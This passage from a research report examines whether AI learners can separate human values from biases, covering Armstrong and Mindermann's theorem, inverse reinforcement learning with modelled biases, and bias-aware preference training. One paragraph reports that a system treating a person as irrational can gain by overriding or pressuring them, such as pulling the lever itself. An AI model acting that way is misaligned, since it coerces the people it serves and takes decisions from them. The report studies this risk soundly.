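This is a sound objection to treating a lower omission bias rate as progress in itself. A model could reach 0% by always letting the deer live or by always having it put down, and the benchmark can't show which is right. The same reasoning is much less convincing when Dentella and colleagues apply it to the tendency to say "no". It is hard to think of a value that would justify giving opposite advice to two people with the same problem because one asked whether to leave and the other whether to stay.

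Some preference for inaction is easier to defend. A chatbot usually knows only a few sentences about the user's life, and quitting a job is harder to undo than waiting. A developer could reasonably want this caution, but would have to choose it deliberately and limit it to cases where wrongly waiting does less harm than wrongly acting. That may not be true when a scheduled operation will go ahead unless someone cancels it.

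## Can observed behaviour alone tell values from biases?

Observed behaviour alone cannot distinguish values from biases, so someone has to tell the learner what counts as an error. Even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation is compatible with any values, because any mismatch between the two can be attributed to errors. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't seem to help, although the argument that it fails is less rigorous.

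### Any values fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses three mathematical objects to describe a person. The policy, π, specifies what the person does in each situation. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person values it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those values and that way of choosing would do exactly what the person does.

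Their argument gives the learner an unrealistic advantage by assuming it already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Watching the person for longer would teach it nothing, but it still has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. For example, a woman who gardens every weekend might hate gardening, if her planner makes her garden regardless of what she wants. This explanation is implausible, but it predicts her behaviour perfectly.

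Behaviour doesn't reveal the planner either. Any planner capable of producing the policy will do so under some reward function. For example, we can always describe people as perfectly rational by supposing they wanted to do whatever they did.

### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose a person is standing next to a lever. Pulling it would save five people and kill one, and the person doesn't pull it. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

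| Explanation | Reward for pulling | Reward for not pulling | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values lives but has an omission bias | −0.2 | −1 | Chooses inaction unless acting is far better |
| Values not acting and reasons perfectly | 0 | 1 | Chooses the highest reward |
| Wants to pull the lever but always chooses wrongly | 1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest reward |

The explanations fit the same behaviour but differ on what an AI system should do for the person. The system should pull the lever if the person values lives or wants to pull it, and leave it alone if the person values not acting.

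Watching the person make more choices would show how strong their preference for inaction is, but not whether it is a value or a bias. Suppose they will kill one person to save 20 but not to save 19. Their preference for not acting is then worth between 18 and 19 lives to them. The learner will predict the same choices whether it puts this weight in the reward function, as a value, or in the planner, as a bias. But its own actions will differ, because it will copy the person's threshold of 20 in the first case and pull the lever to save two people in the second. Paired frames also can't show whether the preference is a value or a bias.

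Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, which do less harm. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a larger family of equivalent reward functions. We can assign each situation an arbitrary number, add it (suitably discounted) to the reward when the person enters that situation, and subtract it when they leave, without changing the best course of action. These ambiguities exist even for people who never make mistakes, and where they matter, a learner can resolve them by watching such people in enough different environments. More environments can't resolve the ambiguity about the lever, because a planner can contain a different error for each environment.

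### How wrong could the learner be?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the difference between the total reward from the best policy and the total reward from the policy the AI system follows. They borrow a bound that Everitt and others proved in 2017 for a similar problem. Whatever policy π the system follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

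The right-hand side is half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. So there is always a reward function, compatible with everything the person does, under which the system's regret is at least half that maximum.

For any reward function R, whatever a policy gains under R, it loses under the opposite function, −R. The policy's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of the two regrets must be half that gap or more.

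Suppose one option in the lever example is worth 1 and the other −1, so the worst possible regret is 2. A system that always pulls has a regret of 0 if pulling is the good option and 2 if it is the bad one. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in either case, and no strategy can guarantee a lower average.

The bound concerns the worst case across all reward functions, including many that no human has ever had, so it does not predict how badly real systems will do. We could reasonably shrink it by assuming that nobody wants as many deaths as possible, but we cannot learn that from the behaviour alone.

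### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Infinitely many theories fit any set of scientific data too, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They construct three simple but useless explanations, which they call degenerate.

| Planner and reward | What the person values | How the person chooses | The lever |
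|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows π whatever the rewards | Has no reason to leave it alone but does so anyway |
| (p_g, R_π) | Doing exactly what π specifies | Takes the highest immediate reward | Wants to leave it alone and succeeds |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Doing anything except what π specifies | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Wants to pull it and fails |

Here R_π is 1 for the action the person takes and 0 for every other action, and p_g is a "greedy" planner that looks only one step ahead. A learner that accepted the first explanation would be indifferent to every outcome. It would imitate the person, including their biases, if it accepted the second, and would take any action except the person's if it accepted the third.

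The argument that these explanations are simple has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy when a program applies the planner to the reward function. A program for the policy therefore needs to be hardly longer than a program for the simplest compatible pair.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.

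A similar trick works on the correct explanation of a person's behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before choosing, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation, the one people would recognise as separating values from biases, is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how large each bias is in each situation, for example that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The degenerate explanations need no such detail, because in two of them the person never makes a mistake and in the third they make the same mistake every time.

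Which explanation seems sensible also depends on who is judging. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A program for the sensible explanation would need to include the judge's standards as well as the behaviour. People have also tried and failed for centuries to write down a simple theory of human rationality.

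These arguments are not a proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about the sensible explanation as a conjecture. The sensible explanation is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces that behaviour might happen to contain the person's real values and biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Even if the conjecture were false, the problem of opposite values would remain, because an instruction to pick the highest score is about as long as one to pick the lowest.

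The paper acknowledges that its results about simplicity are only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. For example, the sensible explanation is the simplest in a language where the single character "0" stands for it. The paper therefore considers only "reasonable" languages, in which the degenerate pairs take little code to build, but nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

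Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate explanations among the simplest, although for two of the three this requires an extra assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a learner could meet that requirement by using one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

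### Why imitation is not enough

In an earlier essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the easy goal inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version far from solved.

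Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but he argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates that person. To make better choices than the person, a system has to identify which parts of the person's behaviour to discard. Its model of human error therefore determines how its choices differ from the person's, and accuracy at predicting behaviour can't show whether that model is right.

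Christiano accepts that simple error models work well enough in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or setting policy. Moral judgements are closer to these latter tasks, since there is no agreed right answer against which to measure errors.

Getting the error model wrong can also give a system a reason to take control. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that models a person as irrational can often score higher by changing or overriding the person's behaviour. A system that classed inaction at the lever as a bias would have reason to pull the lever itself or pressure the person into pulling it. If the person chose not to pull it on considered principle, this would be coercion. The opposite mistake is to treat manipulated behaviour as a value, as when a system shows someone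 manipulative advertisements and infers from the resulting purchases that they love the product.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong's 2017 blog post *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Examples include the Boltzmann-rational model and the claim that leaving the lever alone is a bias, both of which go beyond anything the learner could observe.

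The need for such assumptions is clear from the way a learner would calculate probabilities:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

To work out how probable the behaviour is for someone with values R, the learner needs P(p), the probability of each planner before it sees any behaviour. Suppose it starts 70% confident that the person at the lever values not acting and 30% confident that they have a bias. If both explanations predict every choice with certainty, it will still be 70% confident after a million choices. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. Physicists can use either theory without knowing which is more probable, but a system that acts for someone does need to know, because the right action depends on which explanation is true.

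Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to the is-ought problem, David Hume's observation that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be without a further premise. Similarly, calling part of a person's behaviour a mistake requires a standard for what they should have done. The comparison isn't exact, since what a person wants is arguably a fact about that person.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assuming a normative framework and estimating its details from data only moves the gap between "is" and "ought". This is true, but it is still useful because people can criticise an assumption once it is written down. The paper's deeper objection is that treating human values as a utility function is already a normative commitment, and a false one. Smart and colleagues likewise conclude that alignment research has quietly adopted its view of value from economics. If some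 values can't be compared on one scale, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests, then no single reward function is the right one, and the learner's task is harder than Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

### Can people supply the missing assumptions?

The most natural reply to the theorem is that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. For example, almost everyone thinks anchoring, where people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, is a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this point. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share normative assumptions, which engineers could try to give to a learner.

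In a sequel, also titled *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposes that much of what we call rationality is a theory of what shouldn't matter. He imagines three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, people hear a random number before making an offer. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them, and in the third, the insult or compliment is also broadcast to the world. He expects all three to affect what people will pay, but he would call the effect of the number a bias, that of the public insult perfectly rational, and that of the private insult something in between.

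Borrowed assumptions should therefore work well for wording effects. They are least helpful for the lever case, because people disagree about whether it matters that a harm comes from acting.

Asking the person does not solve the problem either, because speech is also behaviour. The policy already includes everything a person would say, every regret they would express and every correction they would make to an AI system's choices, so the theorem covers all of these. A learner can treat them as evidence about values, or treat a later "I wish I had pulled it" as evidence of a bias, only by assuming that such statements and corrections are usually sincere and well informed.

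In Armstrong's example, a person is randomly given either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword or unhappy if they get the iPhone. If we assume that stated regret is accurate, the person prefers the sword. This doesn't show that they are rational, because they might have wanted to hide their preference and failed. But if they also try to get the sword every time they have the chance, the theory that they always want the sword and act accordingly is much simpler than the theory that they fail at both their lies and their plans. Simplicity alone couldn't distinguish values from biases, but it becomes useful when combined with a normative assumption like the one about regret.

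The assumption about regret has exceptions. People praise presents they dislike when the giver is in the room, and someone at the lever might express regret to avoid looking callous. We could ask people which expressions of regret are genuine, but then we would have to trust those answers. Training a system to recognise lies has the same problem, because people have to label the examples. Testimony is still evidence, and a wish that someone repeats in private, after reflection and to their own disadvantage, is better evidence than a remark to a relative. But that ranking is also a normative assumption.

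### Looking inside the person

If behaviour isn't enough, the process behind it might reveal more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, bets as though his is even stronger, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could read her thoughts like a computer program, we could check whether she was estimating probabilities from the cards or from Bob's manner.

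This works only if we know what each part of the program represents, which is hard to establish for a brain. It requires a further normative assumption, that the goals represented in someone's head are their values. If the person at the lever felt both a strong aversion to acting and a wish to save the five, a brain scan that detected both would not show which one the system should serve.

*Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a short rule can pick out human values even if the values themselves are extremely complicated. Armstrong gives the example of a rule that searches an agent's code for one component that scores outcomes and another that uses those scores to choose actions, then reports the scores as the agent's values. This rule can be much shorter than the values it finds. It would find nothing in a human brain, which has no such tidy components, but Armstrong hopes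 a more elaborate rule could extract people's preferences from their mental models of the world.

Language models may be another source of normative assumptions, because their training text is full of people explaining one another's motives and mistakes. A system could use a model to judge whether a described action was a slip or a choice. This may work well for everyday behaviour, but it is riskier for omission bias. Several chatbots favour inaction more strongly than people do, and could class a preference for inaction as a value because of their own bias.

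Any assumption drawn from familiar cases must also extend to unfamiliar ones. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) discusses how an AI system might sensibly extend a concept when circumstances change, as physicists did with mass when they adopted special relativity. A system that learned the concept of "harm" from accidents and insults would need to extend it in a similar way before applying it to, say, editing the genes of future people.

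### What recent work adds

The following papers from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with the theorem. They show how much a learner can recover given assumptions about the planner or the reward function.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proves that a learner can identify both the players' rewards and how reliably they choose from their behaviour in certain competitive games. The proof assumes that the players' errors follow a known formula with one unknown number for randomness, β, and that the overall scale of the rewards is known. Fixing the scale lets the learner separate β from the size of the reward gap, which is usually difficult. If the assumed scale is wrong, the method still recovers the relative importance of different features. But the formula doesn't include systematic biases, so the method would have to treat a consistent preference for inaction as part of the reward.

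*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that when a person's goal is obvious, such as winning a game, researchers can treat the reward as known and infer the person's beliefs instead. This approach doesn't carry over to moral judgements, because there the goal is what we are trying to find out.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still discovering how to get what they want. If an observer assumes only that their performance approaches the best possible over time, it can identify just their favourite action in each situation. It would know that someone prefers to leave the lever alone, but not whether saving 20 people would change their mind. If the observer assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational, it can estimate their whole reward function, because such people choose slightly worse options more often than terrible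 ones. This assumption is unrealistic, according to the paper, since perfectly Boltzmann-rational people would have to know exactly how good each option was.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values, arguing that values have a rational structure. This could help with the lever if the person's other commitments counted for or against their holding a rule against killing. The approach relies on the normative assumption that people's values are coherent. It also leaves open what to do when values rest on false beliefs, such as whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless.

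RLHF must assume some model of how people form preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way an existing model assumes, rather than looking for a more accurate model. If this works, the inference would be more accurate by the model's own standard, but someone would still have to decide whether the model describes a good way to choose.

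## How can a learner build human biases into its model?

A learner can treat a bias as part of how people choose, estimate its strength from their answers, and exclude the bias from the values it infers. This often works well in simulations if the designers know what kind of bias to look for. It is much less clear whether this works for moral judgements, because most of the experiments used simulated people or questions with known right answers.

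### A worked model of omission bias

Suppose people answer a dilemma in paired frames. In the X frame, acting brings outcome X and not acting brings Y. In the Y frame, acting brings Y and not acting brings X. Let v be how much people prefer X to Y, and let b be the pull towards inaction. We can add b to the Boltzmann-rational model:

log-odds of acting in the X frame = β(v − b)

log-odds of acting in the Y frame = β(−v − b)

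The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share who act to the share who don't. If 60% act in the X frame and 20% in the Y frame, the log-odds are 0.41 and −1.39. Half their difference gives βv ≈ 0.90, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives βb ≈ 0.49. Without the pull, the share choosing X would be 1/(1 + exp(−0.90)), or about 71%.

A learner that saw only the X frame would conclude that 60% favour X, and one that saw only the Y frame would conclude that 80% do. A simple average of the two gives 70%, so the model adds little here. It adds more when the pull is strong. If only 30% act in the X frame and 5% in the Y frame, the X frame alone suggests that most people oppose X. Averaging the two frames puts support for X at 62.5%, and the model puts it at 74%.

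These figures depend on everyone having the same v and b. The original answers would also fit a population in which 60% want X, 20% want Y and 20% never act. The totals don't show which outcome the last group would choose without the pull, so true support for X could be from 60% to 80%. Showing both frames to the same people would reveal how large this group is, but not what its members would choose if they had to. The estimate of b also includes any habit of answering "no", unless answering "no" means acting in some of the questions.

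Treating b as an error is a normative assumption, and it affects whether the learner should act only when the pull is stronger than the preference between outcomes. In the example, with β set to 1, acting to bring about X is worth 0.90 if b is an error and 0.41 if it is a value, so the learner should act in either case. If v were only 0.30, acting would be worth 0.30 if b is an error and −0.19 if it is a value. A learner that assigned probability p to b being an error would expect acting to be worth 0.30 − 0.49(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 39%.

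### Adding known biases by hand

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts two ways to make a model of human behaviour more accurate. Researchers can add detail by hand, as in the omission model, or have the learner infer the details from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built two kinds of error into the learner's model by hand, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They represented inconsistency by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

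In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth gets to the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. If Alice had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to another doughnut shop closer to where she started, so a standard model can explain her route only as noise.

The researchers' program considered many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculated how probable the observed route was under each. It inferred that either Alice's choices were very random or she had failed to foresee the temptation. If she had failed to foresee it, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist them.

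In another example, someone ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, whereas a model that left out inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Fifty people judged the same three walks, and 54% of them chose the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their program, but the seven-point margin of error includes an even split. Another experiment gives stronger support. When 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, they gave the highest ratings to those about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, although they had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café.

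Modelling beliefs is useful for moral judgements too. A learner whose model contained only b would mistake a parent's belief that a vaccine is dangerous for omission bias. Using human judges to check the learner's inferences is a bigger problem, because judges who share the bias may not think it needs explaining. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to using human judgement as the standard.

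*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to attention. A driver who doesn't brake for a cyclist may care about the cyclist's safety but not have noticed them. The researchers inferred which objects drivers attend to in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers were artificial agents.

### Learning the biases from data

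Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so it would help if a learner could discover them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner. Given a map and the rewards on it, the network predicts where a person would go. To infer unknown rewards, the learner keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the predicted routes match the observed ones.

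Because any values fit any behaviour, the method needs assumptions. It assumes that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One version also gives the learner the person's rewards in some of the tasks, and another assumes that the person is close to optimal.

They tested both versions on simulated people. One planned perfectly, and five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting. Six more were copies of these with random noise added to their choices. The table shows, for each set of six, the average share of the highest possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards.

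| Planner used to infer rewards | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational choices | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on the person, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained on the person, assumed close to optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect choices | 96% | 48% |

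Without noise, learning a person's biases was no better on average than assuming perfect choices. The exact calculation that assumed perfect choices did best, even though five of the six people were biased, because the network's inaccuracies did more damage than ignoring the biases. With noise, the learned planners did far better than those that assumed perfect or near-perfect choices, but so did the Boltzmann assumption. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. A learner that knew some of their rewards achieved about 99%, compared with 75% to 77% under the Boltzmann assumption.

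The experiment also supports Christiano's point that accurate predictions don't guarantee correct values. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, which built in the assumption that people are close to optimal. When they skipped this step, the reward collected fell to under 3% of the maximum. Yet the network trained without the step predicted 72% of moves on new maps for the person who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the network trained with it. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of the same person's moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum.

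Applying the method to moral judgements would require some cases in which we already know what people value. The learner could estimate how strongly omission bias pulls people towards inaction in those cases, then apply that estimate to disputed ones. But omission bias varies so much between studies that the estimate may be wrong for the disputed cases. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

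### Biased behaviour can reveal more

A bias that the learner understands can make people's values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths. Every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses made behaviour more informative about a person's rewards than perfectly rational behaviour, for at least one strength. The learner had to know both the kind of irrationality and its strength.

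The reason is that rational people with different values sometimes behave the same way. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four levels of concern for speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their level of concern, so the learner could infer almost nothing about their values by watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour gave the learner about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

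Omission bias could help in the same way. Suppose we already know that everyone prefers X to Y and want to know by how much. People without the bias would all act to bring about X, so we would learn nothing new from their choices. People with a known bias of strength b act only if the strength of their preference, v, is greater than b, so we can infer from their choices whether it is. Changing the stakes would narrow down v further.

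This doesn't mean biased data are generally better. Chan and colleagues compared rational behaviour with the most informative strength of each irrationality, and many other strengths made inference worse. They simulated all the people, because with real people they would have had no independent way to check the inferred rewards.

### Prospect theory in language model training

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In their 1992 estimate, losses typically weigh 2.25 times as much as gains of the same size. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar curve into language model training. Annotators only need to mark each answer as good or bad, and training makes good answers more probable and bad ones less so. An answer has little influence once it is far from the reference point, which here is roughly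 how far the model has moved from its starting version.

KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On one set of mathematics problems, the model trained with KTO solved 53.5% and the model trained on comparisons solved 40.0%.

However, KTO doesn't correct biased labels. Its default settings give gains and losses equal weight. When the researchers gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, which is close to the estimate for humans, the model's score on another set of reasoning problems fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when annotators disagree about two answers, the default version moves the model towards the one most of them prefer. This helps when the minority was careless, but not when the question's wording misled the majority.

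### Giving less weight to suspect labels

Horter and colleagues try to correct the labels themselves. Standard training uses the same β for every comparison, but they give each comparison its own:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

A second language model, acting as a judge, estimates D, the probability that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. The parameter θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. The estimate is based on both the question and the annotator's answer, so an annotator who avoids a common error on a tricky question keeps a high β.

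A β that varies between labels can reverse a ranking, which a constant β cannot do. When two answers have equal rewards, each label pushes their rewards apart in proportion to its β. Suppose k = 5 and θ = 0.5, and the judge gives biased choices a D of 0.8 and correct choices a D of 0.2. The biased choices then have a β of 0.18 and the correct ones a β of 0.82. With three biased choices for every correct one, the total weights are 0.55 for the biased answer and 0.82 for the correct answer, so the correct answer gets the higher reward. With five biased choices for every correct one, the weights are 0.91 and 0.82, so the biased answer gets the higher reward.

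The table shows how often the language model answered correctly after training on different mixtures of simulated labels. Before training, it answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Standard training, β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second model improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after training with adjusted β and three biased labels for each correct one. On a smaller set of 21 questions, adjusted β gave 49.2% correct answers and fixed values gave 9% to 10%, but 21 questions are too few to show a reliable improvement over the untrained model.

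The method depends on how accurately the judge identifies the biased choice. The judge was right in 82% of pairs overall, but its accuracy varied by type of bias. For each of the 21 types on which it was more than 85% accurate, adjusted β beat standard training by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most one point.

The judge also had help that would be hard to provide for moral questions. For each type of bias, the researchers used 20 examples with known answers to test whether the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts if it was. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct from biased choices. The questions mostly concerned errors such as the gambler's fallacy, whereas most moral dilemmas have no known answers to check a judge against. A judge with an omission bias of its own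 might also treat well-considered decisions to act as biased.

A judge that can detect omission bias could still make matters worse if it is given only one frame. Suppose it flags every choice of inaction and gives it a β of 0.18, but gives every choice to act a β of 0.82. In the Y frame of the worked example, 20 of 100 people act to bring about Y and 80 choose inaction, which brings about X. The weights are 16.4 for Y and 14.6 for X, so the learner would rank Y higher, although about 71% of people favour X in the worked model. In the X frame, it would rank X higher. The learner would therefore give the higher rank to whichever outcome requires action, replacing omission bias with action bias.

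### What annotators believe about the system

Some apparent bias may come from what annotators believe about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a clumsy driver may go over the edge. Some preference models assume annotators judge each action as if the system will behave perfectly afterwards. In the paper's alternative, they judge it by how they expect this particular system to behave.

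The paper also proves a limit on the damage that a mistaken belief can do. If an annotator misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward. The discount factor γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a mistake of 1 unit reduces total reward by at most 10 units. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and a system that learns each situation separately, so it doesn't cover language models.

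In a simulated version of the cliff problem, the researchers varied how often the system moved at random and how often the annotator thought it did. When the system never moved at random, labels from an annotator who knew this led to an average reward of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels from one who expected random moves half the time. When the system moved at random half the time, labels from an annotator who knew this led to an average reward of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels from one who expected no random moves. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness.

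An experiment with real people tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. Participants watched a video of a car driving safely, a video of a car crashing, or no video, and then compared pairs of driving clips. Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who saw safe driving, but neither group differed reliably from those who saw no video. The evidence is modest because only 146 of 259 participants passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 people per group and only answers given with extreme confidence.

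This gives another explanation for why people prefer inaction in moral judgements. An annotator who doubts that a chatbot understands a family dispute has good reason to prefer the answer that advises waiting. The worked model would include this caution in b, and a learner that subtracted b would lose a sensible safeguard. The caution should fade as systems improve, so labels collected for an older system may make a newer one too passive.

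### What happens if the model of the bias is wrong?

Every model of human bias is wrong in some respects, so it matters how much small mistakes affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on a case where the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the learner observed, which is unlikely in practice.

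The encouraging result sets a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model measures how far the person's real choices differ from its predictions, and c is a positive constant that describes how choices respond to reward. Halving the error halves the limit. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make a person turn away from it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also gave a simple navigation problem that violates it.

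They then collected data from ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect flying inferred the wrong position. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers made the model more like the real players.

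Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and measure error in a misleading way. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing how courses of action rank, while reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. This is a strong objection to the theorem, but it matters less for the spacecraft experiment, where the unknown was a single position and distance from the true position is a sensible measure of error.

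Skalse and Abate instead use a scale on which 0 means that two reward functions rank every course of action identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5. This is because the arbitrary numbers we can add on entering a situation and subtract on leaving it cancel out only with the correct factor. If the true factor is 0.90 and the learner uses 0.91, adding and subtracting 1,000 leaves a difference of 10 each time, which can outweigh real rewards of about 1. Small errors about what actions lead to are just as dangerous. But a wrong value of β doesn't change the ranking if people really are Boltzmann-rational, because it only rescales the rewards.

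These are worst-case results that allow for every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded. The results about discounting and the effects of actions mainly concern sequences of decisions, whereas moral data often consist of single choices between described outcomes.

Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noise. In one test, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

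A wrong estimate of the bias's strength can still reverse a close decision. Suppose 45% of people act in the X frame, and there are no answers for the Y frame, so the learner uses an estimate of βb from another study. It will infer that most people prefer Y if the estimate is below about 0.2, and X if it is above. Omission bias varies enough between dilemmas for an estimate from another study to fall on the wrong side of that threshold. Collecting answers to both frames of each dilemma would let the learner estimate the bias directly.

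## Can better questions produce less biased moral data?

Better questions can reduce some biases. Showing people two cases side by side reduces outcome bias. Asking people to choose a policy as if they did not know whether they would be young or old removed a self-serving bias. Other methods help researchers detect inconsistent answers or understand people's reasons, but there is little evidence that these methods make moral judgements less biased.

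| Method | Effect on a measured bias |
|---|---|
| Comparing two cases side by side | Less outcome bias, but apparently no less omission bias |
| Choosing without knowing who one will be | Removed older people's self-serving opposition to favouring the young |
| Repeating, rewording and reordering questions | Exposes inconsistency, and random order cancels effects of position |
| Training annotators to apply a given rule | Answers fit the rule better, but no test on a moral bias |
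| Interviews | Unknown |
| Public input to a chatbot's rules | Less social bias in one chatbot, but no test on the participants' own judgements |

### Where bias can enter a kidney exchange

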